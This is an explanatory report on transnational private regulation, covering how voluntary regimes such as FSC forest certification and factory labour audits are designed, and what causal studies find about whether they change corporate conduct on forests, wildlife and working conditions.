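# Transnational Private Regulation: Whether Voluntary Regimes Change Corporate Conduct, and What This Implies for AI Safety Frameworks

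## What is transnational private regulation, and how could voluntary rules change what companies do?

Transnational private regulation is a term from law and political science for rules on cross-border business conduct that are written, monitored or enforced mainly by non-state bodies, such as companies, trade associations, campaign groups or mixtures of the three. These rules cover logging, factory labour, food safety, advertising, bank lending and internet domain names. Verbruggen and Paiement (2017), in *Transnational Private Regulation*, call the medieval law merchant arguably the first example, but most of the spread across industries has come since 1990.

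Most of these rules form voluntary regimes, meaning no law obliges a company to join. Vogel (2006), in *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, calls them "civil regulation" and defines the term by independence from public authority, so a company that breaks the rules faces social or market penalties instead of legal ones. The word "voluntary" can mislead, because a supplier whose largest customers all demand a certificate can legally refuse it but has little practical choice.

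Scholars disagree about why companies accepted such rules. One account is that trade outgrew national law, governments failed to agree on common rules, and private bodies filled the gap. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber and paper, fits that account. According to FSC's *Our History*, environmentalists, businesses and community leaders founded it after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio produced no agreement to stop deforestation. The sociologist Tim Bartley, whose 2007 article Verbruggen and Paiement summarise, thinks the need for rules explains too little. In his account, certification was a compromise that came out of political fights over how to regulate global business. The disagreement matters because companies have their own reasons to follow a rule that makes trade easier, but if a rule was adopted to settle a dispute, they may want to do only enough to keep it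 settled.

### Writing, checking and penalising

Any regulatory regime, public or private, involves writing rules, finding out who breaks them, and correcting or penalising breaches. Scott states in *Beyond Taxonomies of Private Authority in Transnational Regulation* that setting standards does not by itself make a regime, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the same three tasks for would-be private regulators of AI.

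*Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* (Marx, Depoorter and colleagues, 2024) describes how different organisations usually divide the tasks for certified goods such as coffee or timber. A standards organisation sets principles and turns them into indicators that an auditor can measure. A certification body then audits the farm or forest, once at the start and again at intervals. This is a third-party audit because the auditor is neither the company being audited nor its customer. By issuing a certificate, the certification body states that the site meets the standard. An accreditation body checks that the auditors are competent. Outsiders can file complaints, which matters because an auditor sees a site on only a few days a year.

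Scott's *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation* sorts those who can impose penalties by their relation to the company. The company can discipline its own staff, a buyer can cancel a contract, and an association can warn, fine or expel a member. Consumers, investors and certifiers can withdraw their money or approval. Scott compares this with Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator starts with advice and warnings and moves towards prosecution and loss of licence only if the company does not respond. The mild steps work because harsher ones can follow. Private regimes can have trouble at the top of the pyramid because expulsion may be too drastic to use and leaves the former member under no private rules.

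### Six regimes

The six regimes below divide the three tasks in quite different ways.

| Regime | Began | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council | 1993 | Members in environmental, social and economic chambers | Accredited certification bodies | The certificate and use of the label |
| Labour codes and factory audits | Early 1990s | Brands and retailers, sometimes with unions and campaigners | The buyer's staff or outside auditors | The buyer's orders |
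| Credit rating agencies | 1909 | The agencies | The agencies' analysts | A good rating, and with it cheap borrowing |
| Kimberley Process (rough diamonds) | 2000 (talks), 2003 (scheme) | Governments | Governments, with industry and campaigners as observers | Trade with other participants |
| Equator Principles (project lending) | 2003 | Member banks | The banks, with periodic independent reviews | For a bank, its listing; for a borrower, the loan |
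| ICANN (internet domain names) | 1998 | A board with global membership, after consultation | ICANN's own staff | The contract or accreditation to run or sell domain names |

The FSC held its founding assembly in Toronto in 1993, according to FSC's regional history, and became a legal entity in Mexico in 1994, so sources give either year as its founding date. Its three chambers carry equal weight, according to FSC US's *Who We Are*. The Equator Principles require full signatories to undertake an independent review at least once every three years, and a public register, the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*, shows which banks have left and under what category of de-listing. Labour codes are a family of schemes with no single founder. Each involves a lead firm, meaning the brand, retailer or buyer whose orders give it power over its suppliers.

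Two of the six are private only in part. The Kimberley Process describes itself as an intergovernmental forum. Its 60 participants represent 86 states, which control diamond imports and exports by law. Industry and civil society groups monitor the scheme as observers. The scheme can impose a heavy penalty. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reports that it barred the Republic of Congo from the legitimate diamond trade in 2004, after a review mission concluded that smugglers had brought in nearly all the country's declared stones.

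Rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They write criteria for creditworthiness rather than a code of conduct, but a borrower who wants a good rating has to meet those criteria. Part of their power came from American regulators, who from the 1930s used the agencies' ratings to decide which bonds banks could hold. Such mixtures of public and private authority are common. *The Conceptual and Constitutional Challenge of Transnational Private Regulation* (Scott, Cafaggi and Senden, 2011) describes regimes that combine firms, associations, campaign groups and often governments.

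### How a voluntary rule could change conduct

The first incentive certification schemes offer is money. Marx and colleagues explain that, in theory, a certified producer gets access to more buyers, a higher price or a guaranteed minimum price. The value of these benefits depends on how many buyers want the label. In coffee and many other crops, certified supply exceeds demand, so premiums fall and growers sell part of their certified harvest as ordinary produce. A 2018 review by Carlos Oya and colleagues, which Marx and colleagues cite, found that certification raised the prices smallholders received and slightly raised their income from the certified crop, but had no significant effect on total household income. A reward of that size might pay for a cheap change in farming practice but is unlikely to pay for an expensive one.

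Reputation influences companies more through fear of damaging it than through hope of improving it. Campaigners for the FSC used boycotts and publicity to push large retailers into signing up, and the retailers then had a brand to protect. Reputational pressure can also work without consumers. Scott cites Lisa Bernstein's research on the diamond exchanges, where a trader who does not promptly obey an arbitration ruling may have the ruling and their photograph displayed in trading rooms around the world. Somebody has to notice the breach and care about it, so this pressure is weak on a company the public has never heard of.

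That company may still have a well-known customer that can make compliance a condition of its orders. Large supermarkets do this with food safety standards such as GlobalGap, and a small grower who sells to only one or two chains can hardly refuse. Writing the standard into a contract also gives the buyer formal remedies, which are to reject goods, withhold payment or leave. Scott warns that this enforcement is largely hidden from view, and that businesses settle a surprising share of contract disputes without looking at the contract. A buyer who needs the shipment on time has a reason to overlook a breach.

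Contracts can also spread a rule without any threat. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a body of leading banks, publishes a standard agreement for trading derivatives outside exchanges. Banks use it because shared terms save them from negotiating each deal from scratch.

Some bodies have more power over companies because they own or manage a resource that companies cannot do without, known as a control point. Scott traces the underlying idea to the legal theorist Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that when the state protects property, it also gives the owner power to set conditions for others. Scheltema (2014), in *Assessing Effectiveness of International Private Regulation in the CSR Arena*, treats regimes that govern access to a scarce resource, such as ICANN's domain names or finance from the World Bank's private lending arm, as a separate model. Control points can also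 help enforce public rules. American prosecutors could not reach the owners of gambling servers abroad, so banks enforced the ban on internet gaming instead.

All of this assumes that the company is able to comply. Scott draws on an older distinction between "amoral calculators", who comply when it is in their interest, and firms that lack the capacity to comply at all. Penalties do little for firms that lack capacity, but training might help, and a regime can provide it. For instance, the European Advertising Standards Alliance issues recommendations from which newer national bodies learn how to run a complaints system. Marx and colleagues suggest that standards that build producers' skills may work better in practice, but fewer producers may adopt them because they require more contact with each one.

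Finally, a company may accept a private rule to avoid government regulation. Vogel notes that industries developed some codes for this reason. The threat of government regulation can also strengthen a private regime once it exists. Self-regulation in the American nuclear power industry depended in some cases on being able to call in the government regulator, which Joseph Rees called the "gorilla in the closet". But a company that fears legislation has a reason to look well governed, and for a while a convincing document may achieve that as well as a change in conduct.

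### Policies on paper

Sociologists call this gap decoupling. An organisation adopts a policy but does not change its practice. This need not involve fraud, since a head office can sign a code in good faith and never give the purchasing department the time or money to apply it. Bemelmans and Maertens (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of corporate-driven smallholder cocoa certification schemes in Indonesia*, report a similar concern about food companies that use sustainability standards to build a reputation without a strong commitment on the farms.

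Compliance is often partial. Marx and colleagues cite research by Janina Grabs, which found that certified coffee smallholders more often adopted environmental practices that also saved them money than practices with long-term costs, such as growing coffee among diverse trees. An audit that reports only an overall pass would not show this difference.

A company can also follow a rule without serving the rule's purpose. Marx and colleagues describe a study of coffee growers in Uganda and Ethiopia in which Rainforest Alliance certification reduced child labour, but boys' schooling did not improve and girls' schooling fell slightly. Fairtrade certification raised schooling without reducing child labour. A researcher who had measured only child labour or only schooling would have missed half of these results.

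### What would have happened anyway

Suppose that certified forests lose fewer trees than uncertified ones. Certification may be the cause, or the owners who applied for it may already have been more careful. Marx and colleagues point out that cost and lack of capacity keep many smallholders out of certification, so members may well be richer and better organised than non-members before they join. This kind of pre-existing difference is called a selection effect. To measure what the rule did, a researcher needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened at the same sites without it. Nobody can observe that, so every method relies on a substitute for it.

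Here is an invented example, with annual forest loss as a share of the forest on each group of sites.

| Invented figures | Before certification | After certification | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sites | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| Uncertified sites | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Gap between them | 2 points | 5 points | 3 points |

After certification, loss was 5 points lower at certified sites than at uncertified ones, but 2 points of that gap existed before any site was certified. Loss at the certified sites fell by 6 points, which also overstates the certificate's effect because loss fell by 3 points at the uncertified sites, perhaps because timber prices dropped. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of (10 − 4) − (12 − 9) = 3 points.

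This method is called difference-in-differences. It removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It assumes that, without certificates, loss on the certified sites would have fallen by the same 3 points as elsewhere. If the owners had already planned to log less, and loss would have fallen by 5 points anyway, the true effect is 1 point. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it isn't proven.

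The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, but sometimes it does. Marx and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian palm oil in which certification changed deforestation in uncertified supply chains, where illegal clearing declined and legal clearing accelerated. In the invented example, suppose that 1 point of the 9% is clearing that moved from certified sites. Without that shift, the uncertified sites would have ended at 8%, a fall of 4 points. The effect on certified sites would then be 2 points instead of 3, and the extra clearing at uncertified sites would offset part of that gain.

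Matching addresses selection more directly. The researcher pairs each certified site with an uncertified one that is similar in ways that affect logging, such as slope, distance to a road and past forest loss, and then compares outcomes within the pairs. This works only if no unmeasured difference influences both the decision to join and the outcome. A manager's conscientiousness, for example, could influence both, and satellite data don't measure it. Researchers therefore often match first and then compare changes over time, which also removes the effect of unmeasured differences whose influence stays constant.

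In a randomised trial, the researcher chooses at random which sites come under the rule. With enough sites, both groups will have similar proportions of careful and careless managers, even if the researcher does not measure how careful they are. A trial still assumes that treating one site does not affect another and that sites do not drop out of the two groups for different reasons, and its result may not hold in another country or industry. The larger obstacle is that companies choose whether to join a voluntary regime, and few would let a researcher make that choice at random. Researchers can more easily randomise one part of a regime, such as which factories receive training, but the trial then measures the effect of the training, not of the whole regime.

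## Does Forest Stewardship Council certification protect forests?

The environmental groups that helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) wanted to slow tropical deforestation, and researchers still disagree about whether certification has done so. Some studies of individual logging areas find that it reduced forest loss, and others find no effect. The recent satellite-based comparisons between countries find no link between certification and forest loss. There is stronger evidence that large animals do better in certified forests, although the difference may partly reflect which companies chose to join.

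### How the scheme works

The FSC's standard is based on ten principles, including legal compliance, the rights of workers and Indigenous peoples, relations with local communities, limits on environmental damage and the protection of especially valuable forests. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, count 57 more detailed criteria under these principles. Many countries also have a national version with indicators suited to local forests.

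Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) report in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* that a forest's certificate lasts five years and that inspectors return every year. The certificate holder pays the inspectors' fees. If inspectors find a breach, they issue a "corrective action request", which tells the manager what to change. A manager who doesn't make the change promptly can lose the certificate.

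In a logged tropical forest, the main requirement of FSC certification is usually "reduced-impact logging". Crews plan their roads and skid trails (the paths machines use to drag logs), choose which way each tree falls and use lighter machinery. The company still cuts trees, and may cut many.

Before a product made from a certified forest's wood can carry the FSC label, the manufacturers, processors and traders that handle the wood need their own chain-of-custody certificates. These let buyers trace the wood back through each firm. A third type of certificate, for "controlled wood", allows firms to mix certified wood with certain kinds of uncertified wood, so a labelled product may contain fibre from forests that no FSC inspector has assessed against the full standard. Panlasigui (2018) notes that laws against illegal timber in the United States, the European Union and Australia have added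 to the demand for outside verification.

The FSC's main rival is the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which covers more land. Dröge and colleagues give these differences:

| | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1993 | 1999 |
| Main founders | Environmental groups | European forestry industry associations |
| Who votes | Environmental, social and economic chambers, each divided into North and South | National bodies and international members, many close to industry |
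| Standards | Global principles that set a minimum everywhere | National standards that PEFC endorses against a benchmark |
| Certified area, 2019 | Over 200 million hectares in 84 countries | 320 million hectares in 38 countries |

They also report that the FSC has stricter rules on auditors' independence. Some forests hold both certificates. Counting these forests only once, Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026) estimate in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* that the two certificates covered about 426 million hectares in 2019, roughly a tenth of the world's forests. The FSC's area has since shrunk, mainly because it suspended certificates in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, far from the tropical forests that prompted the scheme.

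### Forest loss in certified logging areas

Few studies can separate the effect of certification from differences between the owners who apply for it and those who don't. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025), working for the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, searched for studies with strong causal designs in developing countries for *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*. They found enough evidence to calculate average effects for land tenure reform, but the certification studies were too few and too different to combine. Because there is no reliable average effect of certification on forests, the evidence has to be assessed study by study.

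The best-known positive result comes from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared 67 villages whose land overlapped certified logging concessions with 33 similar villages in uncertified ones. (A concession is a right to log a tract of forest, usually granted by the state.) The paper estimates that between 2000 and 2008 certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and increased "perforated" forest, meaning forest beside interior gaps, by about 4 square kilometres per village. Both results would fit selective logging, which leaves most trees standing but opens holes in the canopy.

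The 5-point estimate is quite uncertain. Its standard error is 2.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 point more deforestation to 11 points less. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 67 villages as independent cases. They all lay in four certified concessions, so one unusually good manager could have influenced the result in many villages.

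Miteva and colleagues' arithmetic also has a problem. They subtracted the forest lost between 2006 and 2008 from the forest lost between 2000 and 2006, then compared the results for certified villages and the others. As written, their formula compares six years of loss with two without converting either to a yearly rate. Suppose that certified villages had always lost 2 points a year and the others 1 point, and that certification changed nothing. The formula would give (12 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 4 points, which looks like a benefit. If certified villages had always lost forest more slowly, the same error would hide a real benefit. Matching the villages on slope, poverty, distance to markets and similar features makes such a difference in rates less likely, but does not rule it out.

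Blackman and colleagues studied far more certified sites, using satellite data for 2001 to 2012 to follow 64 Mexican forest units that had held a certificate at some point and 2,946 that never had. They compared the certified units with all the others, with a matched group, and with themselves in years when they held no certificate. In each of these comparisons, clearing was slightly higher under certification, by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points a year, but chance could easily explain the difference. They found no significant effect in particular regions or in particular years after certification either. According to Dröge and colleagues, the version of the study published in 2018 also found no reduction in deforestation.

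The study makes it unlikely that certification greatly reduced forest clearing in Mexico, but it could have missed a modest reduction. Average clearing was only about 0.11% a year, and the published margin of error on the matched estimate runs from roughly a quarter less clearing to about 80% more.

Rana and Sills (2018), in *Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests*, used a method designed for very small numbers of cases. For one certified forest in each of three countries, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of uncertified forests whose tree loss had followed a similar path before certification. The estimated effect is the difference in tree loss between the certified forest and its synthetic control after certification. They compared each difference with placebo effects to judge whether it was larger than chance would produce.

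The results differed across the three forests. In Indonesia, certification reduced tree loss in both years with data. In Gabon, it had no significant effect in any year. In Brazil, a forest owned by the company Orsa Florestal lost less than its synthetic control in the first year, more in each of the next four, and less again in two of the last three. Orsa reportedly earned a 30% price premium on certified timber in 2006, so better access to buyers may have led it to log more. Rana and Sills offer this as one possible explanation for such swings, but their data cannot confirm it.

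A later and larger Brazilian study was more favourable to certification. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, matched small patches of certified forest in the states of Pará and Rondônia with uncertified patches that the authorities had designated for sustainable management. They found lower rates of forest loss under certification between 2001 and 2019, although the result was stronger in some regions than in others. They also found strong selection effects.

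Guatemala is a rare case in which forest managers were required to get certified. After the Maya Biosphere Reserve was created in 1990, the authorities revoked the existing logging contracts there and offered new concessions, mostly to community groups, on condition that the holders obtain an FSC certificate within three years. In *Community and Industrial Forest Concessions*, Bocci and Fortmann (2023) found that from 2001 to 2017 these concessions lost less forest than similar land in the reserve that nobody formally managed, by about 1 percentage point a year.

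A concession also gave its holders exclusive rights to the timber and required an approved management plan. To isolate the certificate's effect, Bocci and Fortmann compared the years before and after each concession obtained it, and found a further reduction of only about 0.02 points a year. That figure probably understates the effect of the FSC requirement, because managers knew that inspectors were coming and had already begun to change their practices. The figure of 1 point overstates it, because it includes the effect of secure land rights and leaves out three concessions that failed and lost their status. Forest loss in those three averaged about twice the rate in the surviving concession run by a similar community of recent settlers. Even in that concession, loss was about 0.7 points a year higher than on comparable unmanaged land.

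Dröge and colleagues summarise several other evaluations, most of which found small effects or none. In Cameroon, Panlasigui found a reduction of 0.03% in one of four regions. In Peru, one team found a reduction of 0.1% in one of three regions, and another found no difference between certified and uncertified concessions. The clearest positive result is from Chile, where Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) found that certification reduced the conversion of natural forest to tree plantations by 13%. Most of the conversion still went ahead, even though the FSC's standard prohibits it and satellites can detect it.

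### Whole countries

Certification could protect one forest while loggers or farmers clear another, so some researchers look at national totals. Dröge and colleagues tested whether countries lost less forest when more of their forest was certified. They used data from more than 113 countries for 2005 to 2019 and controlled for influences such as income, population growth and corruption. They found no significant association for either FSC or PEFC certification, whether they counted all tree loss, only loss due to forestry, or net change after regrowth. Taylor and colleagues also found no association for 2013 to 2023.

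Two other international studies did link FSC certification with less deforestation or more forest cover. Dröge and colleagues point out that both relied on figures governments reported to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The studies that found no such link used satellite images, which don't depend on a government's willingness or ability to measure its own losses.

The national comparisons may be too coarse to detect certification's effect, however. Taylor and colleagues also found no link between forest loss and the share of land under formal protection. Yet they cite a study by Shah and colleagues in which protected areas established between 2000 and 2012 reduced forest loss by about 72% compared with unprotected land. If national data cannot detect an effect that large, they could easily miss a smaller one from certification. Clearing that moves from protected to unprotected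 land could also explain the pattern, in which case the national figures would correctly show little net benefit. An earlier study by Yamamoto and Matsumoto, which Taylor and colleagues cite, reported that some forest loss did shift to uncertified areas.

The national studies give little reason to think that certification in its present form can halt deforestation, but they cannot show whether it protects the forests it covers.

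### Why the results differ

The disagreement arises partly because the forests faced different risks of clearing. An average-sized Mexican forest unit covered about 3,600 hectares and lost fewer than 4 hectares a year. Even if certification had stopped all clearing there, it would have saved only those few hectares, and a statistical study would struggle to detect a smaller effect. In the Brazilian Amazon, farmers and ranchers often follow loggers into the forest, so there is more clearing to prevent.

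This might suggest that certification works best where the state is weak and pressure on the forest is high, as Rana and Sills conclude from their 2024 results. But Blackman and colleagues describe interviews in Ecuador and Bolivia from which Ebeling and Yasué concluded that certification was unlikely to bring significant environmental benefits in countries with little capacity to govern their forests. Both conclusions could be right for different places. Certification has more room to improve forest protection where the state is weak, but companies competing with cheap illegal timber also have less reason to pay for it. Guatemala's recent settlers held concessions near roads and faced cattle ranchers and drug traffickers, and three of their four concessions collapsed.

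Selection also varies from place to place. In Mexico, the organisations that promoted certification started with forests that were already well managed, which pass the audit easily and have little left to improve. In Guatemala, certification was compulsory, so concession holders could not choose whether to apply, but the authorities still decided which land became a concession, and some holders dropped out. Blackman and colleagues note that studies that do not correct for selection generally reach more optimistic conclusions.

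The Kalimantan study also used coarser satellite images, with cells 250 metres across, each covering more than 6 hectares, while the Mexican and Guatemalan studies used cells 30 metres across. Coarse cells blur the small gaps that selective logging leaves. In the Mexican study, some certificates covered only part of a forest unit, but the researchers had to measure the whole unit. That would dilute any effect inside the certified part, although it would also detect clearing displaced to the rest of the unit.

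The most basic difficulty is that deforestation may be the wrong measure. Selective logging takes a few valuable trees and leaves most of the forest standing. If certified crews damage fewer of the remaining trees, the forest is in better condition, but a satellite may record the same tree cover. A satellite can also record a logging road or the gap left by a felled tree as forest loss, even if the trees will grow back. An increase in "loss" at a certified site may therefore mean more legal logging, and logging practices may improve without changing the measured loss. This is a fair defence of the FSC against some of the negative findings, but it can hardly answer all of them, since stopping deforestation was one of the scheme's original purposes.

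### Logging practice, wildlife and workers

Inspectors' correction requests give some idea of what companies must change to meet certification standards. Blackman and colleagues review several studies of these requests, which have mixed findings. Newsom and Hewitt examined requests to 129 certified forests in 21 countries and found that most called for substantive changes on the ground. In an earlier study of more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican forests, Blackman and other co-authors found that most concerned minor procedural matters, and that the requests focused more on social, economic and legal issues than on environmental damage. A third study covered 123 forests in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that inspectors raised a given problem less often when certificates came up for renewal. This may be because managers had fixed the problems or because the worst performers had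 left the scheme.

Field measurements are scarcer. Medjibe and colleagues (2013) found narrower roads and skid trails in a certified forest in Gabon than in a conventionally logged one nearby. Because they compared only one forest of each kind, they could not tell whether certification caused the difference. In Honduras, Kukkonen and colleagues found gentler logging practices but poorer tree regrowth on certified plots. Researchers in Russia's boreal forests found that large-scale clear-cutting was just as common at certified sites as elsewhere.

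Sweden provides a more demanding test because government inspectors visit a random sample of plots before and after felling. They can see whether owners left sensitive habitats, buffer strips and unusual trees intact, as the certification standards require. About 62% of certified plots and 66% of uncertified ones lost some of this protected area. After allowing for differences in location and ownership, researchers found no effect of either FSC or PEFC certification. Neither coarse satellite images nor the choice of deforestation as the outcome can explain this result. However, the study covered small private owners, and Swedish law already required much the same protections. Certification could therefore add something only if its auditors enforced those protections better than the state did, which they apparently did not.

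The strongest evidence in the FSC's favour concerns animals. In western equatorial Africa, much of the harm from logging is indirect, because hunters use the new roads. Certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers access to other meat and send out rangers. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) tested whether certified forests hold more mammals by pairing seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby. Automatic cameras at 474 places took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 species.

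The cameras recorded mammals about 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference was much larger for big animals, which hunters prefer and which recover slowly from losses. The cameras recorded mammals over 100 kilograms 2.7 times as often and forest elephants 2.5 times as often, but there was no difference for mammals under 10 kilograms. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified forests. These results are consistent with certified companies controlling hunting better. If the certified sites had simply been richer in wildlife generally, small animals would probably have been more common there too.

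The study has no photographs from before certification, so it cannot show that the certificate caused the difference. Pairing neighbouring concessions removes many differences in terrain and location, but a company already good at keeping hunters out may also have been more likely to seek a certificate. Zwerts and colleagues included every company in the region that held an FSC certificate between 2018 and 2021 except one, which refused them access. If that company's concessions had more hunting, leaving them out makes the certified group look better than it was. The sample of seven pairs is also small, and the overall difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

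The number of encounters depends on how active the animals are as well as how many there are, because an animal that moves around more passes more cameras. Elephants also range across several concessions and avoid places where people threaten them, and Zwerts and colleagues suggest that they may seek out certified forests. Some of the extra elephants may therefore have come from neighbouring uncertified forests. The refuge would still benefit them, but comparing neighbouring concessions would overstate how much certification increases the region's elephant population.

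Despite these doubts, this is better evidence of a benefit than most of the deforestation studies provide. The measured outcome is close to what the companies did, and the result varies with body size as we would expect if there were less hunting. However, Zwerts and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effects of individual measures, such as closing roads and ranger patrols.

There is less evidence about how certification affects people. Zwerts and colleagues cite research linking certification in African forests to better working and living conditions for employees and more sharing of benefits with neighbouring institutions. In Kalimantan, Miteva and colleagues found that certification reduced villages' dependence on firewood by 33 percentage points and the share of villages reporting respiratory infections by 32 points. It had no significant effect on street lighting or health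 centres. The data came from village leaders, and the researchers could not establish how certification would have improved health. Most of the villagers may never have worked for a logging company, so the results are little evidence of whether certified companies treat loggers better.

### What the Deforestation Inc. investigation can show

In 2023, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its media partners published *Deforestation Inc.*, an investigation into companies that held green certificates from the FSC, PEFC and other schemes. The reporters counted more than 340 certified companies in the forest-products industry that communities, campaigners or government agencies had accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held a certificate when an agency fined or convicted them.

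The FSC expects inspectors to find breaches. Its rules give managers a chance to correct them, and the company loses its certificate if they fail to. It can therefore be argued that a breach by a certified company does not prove that the scheme has failed. That argument is reasonable for minor breaches but less convincing when an agency has convicted the company of a serious offence, because buyers take the label to mean that somebody has already checked.

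The count of 340 cannot show whether certification makes companies behave better or worse. That would also require the number of certified companies and the rate of accusations among similar uncertified companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that 340 of 20,000 certified companies faced accusations, a rate of 1.7%. Certification would look helpful if the rate among similar uncertified companies was 5%, but useless or harmful if it was 1%.

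Even those rates would need careful interpretation, because certified companies may face more accusations simply because they receive more scrutiny. Campaigners have more reason to investigate a company that advertises a green label, and the certification system gives them somewhere to complain. Large exporters may also be more likely both to buy a certificate and to attract reporters. An accusation is also weaker evidence than a conviction, so the 50 or so companies with fines or convictions are the more useful group. They show that a certificate does not guarantee lawful conduct. To judge the auditors, one would have to check whether they missed each offence, or knew about it and let the company keep its certificate.

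## Have labour codes and factory audits improved working conditions?

Clothing and footwear companies regularly inspect their suppliers and give them lists of corrections, much as the FSC does with forests. The main difference is that the penalty comes from the customer, who can stop ordering. Audits have helped correct visible safety faults, but they have done little for the right to form a union, and factories often hide long hours and low pay from the auditors. At Gap Inc., where researchers could isolate the effect of failing an audit, suppliers improved only once the company threatened to take its orders elsewhere.

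### The usual model

Levi Strauss adopted one of the first codes for overseas clothing suppliers in 1992, after activists revealed that some of the workers making its products were in effect indentured servants (Anner 2012, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*). Nike wrote a code the same year, though its managers had at first refused responsibility for factory conditions because the workers were not Nike's employees. By 2008, more than 90% of the 250 largest global companies had a code for their suppliers.

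Gap's programme, described in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020), is fairly typical. Its code covers matters such as overtime, contracts and safety, and suppliers must generally follow the code or local law, whichever is stricter. An auditor visits each factory once a year for a day or two, looks at fire exits and ventilation, checks contracts and payroll records against the law, and interviews managers and 5 to 50 workers. The factory then receives an overall rating and a list of violations with a deadline for correcting each one, and Gap's staff help with the corrections. Gap can stop buying from a factory over labour conditions, but before 2016 it very rarely did.

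Some brands also submit to outside checks. The Fair Labor Association (FLA), which companies, universities and campaign groups govern together, pays auditing firms to inspect about 3% of its members' supplier factories each year. It publishes the results without naming the factories.

### Nike's audit records

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) analyses internal audits that Nike shared with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Nike's most thorough type of audit, a factory that fully complies with the code scores 100. The average first score across 575 factories was 65, and scores ranged from about 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77 and those in South Asia 58. Scores were higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, which suggests that a private code does not make up for a weak state.

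Nike audited 117 of these factories a second time, and their average score rose from 64 to 70. Nike's local staff also gave suppliers an overall grade from A to D, based on everything they had learned from audits and visits. But of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 36% fell, only 22% rose and 42% kept the same grade.

Compliance staff suggested that one reason for the conflict was that Nike announced the thorough audits in advance, so managers could prepare their documents and perhaps coach their workers, while local staff graded what they saw on the factory floor. The grades may also exaggerate the decline. Nike was becoming more demanding in these years, so a factory that had not changed might have received a lower grade. The average grade in 2001 was a B, which left more room to fall than to rise. Locke and colleagues did not compare these factories with ones that Nike did not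 audit, so they could not tell whether conditions would have been worse without the audits. Still, after years of monitoring and millions of dollars, most of the factories had not earned a better grade.

Later research suggests that false records are common. Sarosh Kuruvilla's book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) draws on some 40,000 audits by one large auditing firm, whose auditors considered the information in close to half of them false or unreliable. Factories commonly keep two sets of payroll books, one with the real hours and one for the auditor. In the *ILR Review*'s *Special Issue on Labor Regulation in Global Supply Chains* (2020), Kuruvilla and three co-authors wrote of "practice-outcome decoupling". Unlike in ordinary decoupling, companies do carry out the audits and corrections, but conditions for workers fail to improve.

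### Safety faults and union rights

Even with honest records, auditors would find some kinds of violation far more easily than others. Anner coded all 805 factory audits that the FLA published for 2002 to 2010. Health and safety made up 40% of the violations, and wages, benefits and hours another 31%. Violations of freedom of association, meaning workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike, made up 5%.

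That 5% proves little by itself. An auditor can record a blocked exit, a missing extinguisher and an unguarded machine as three violations in one morning, while a long campaign against a union might count as one. Anner therefore compared the audits with other evidence:

- The FLA also investigated 19 complaints from outsiders. Freedom of association made up 32% of the violations in those cases, and health and safety only 13%.
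- In Guatemala, which independent experts ranked among the worst countries for labour rights, FLA auditors did not find a single violation of freedom of association in nine years.
- Anner scored each country by the number of such violations that auditors found per factory. These scores had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.31 with two independent indices of labour rights, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two indices had a correlation of 0.63 with each other.

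The complaints are a biased sample. Unions and their allies bring them and care most about union rights, and more than half came from Central America and the Caribbean. The country comparison does not depend on who complains, and it also suggests that auditors missed a great deal.

Part of the explanation is that interference with unions is hard to audit. An auditor can measure noise or read a payroll, but an employer can weaken a union by threatening one organiser and promoting another, and neither act leaves much of a record. Workers may not confide in an auditor who visits for two days. Anner thinks the companies' interests also matter. Safer factories protect a brand's reputation, while strong unions can raise costs and interrupt production. During the talks that led to the FLA, companies threatened to leave over a proposal to put pressure on governments that restricted unions. The proposal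 was dropped, and the unions then walked out. Companies later supplied well over half of the FLA's budget, which raises the problem of inspectors depending on the industry they inspect.

The FLA's figures on corrections fit both explanations. Between 2007 and 2010, factories fully or partly corrected 38.5% of the freedom of association violations auditors found, compared with an average of 72% for other kinds. The FLA said these violations are complex and take longer to fix. But the usual remedy was a written policy or a training course, which is unlikely to stop a manager who is deliberately breaking a union. Child labour had the highest correction rate, 85.5%, and is one of the few violations for which brands end a contract immediately. It may also be easier to correct, because the factory can dismiss the child.

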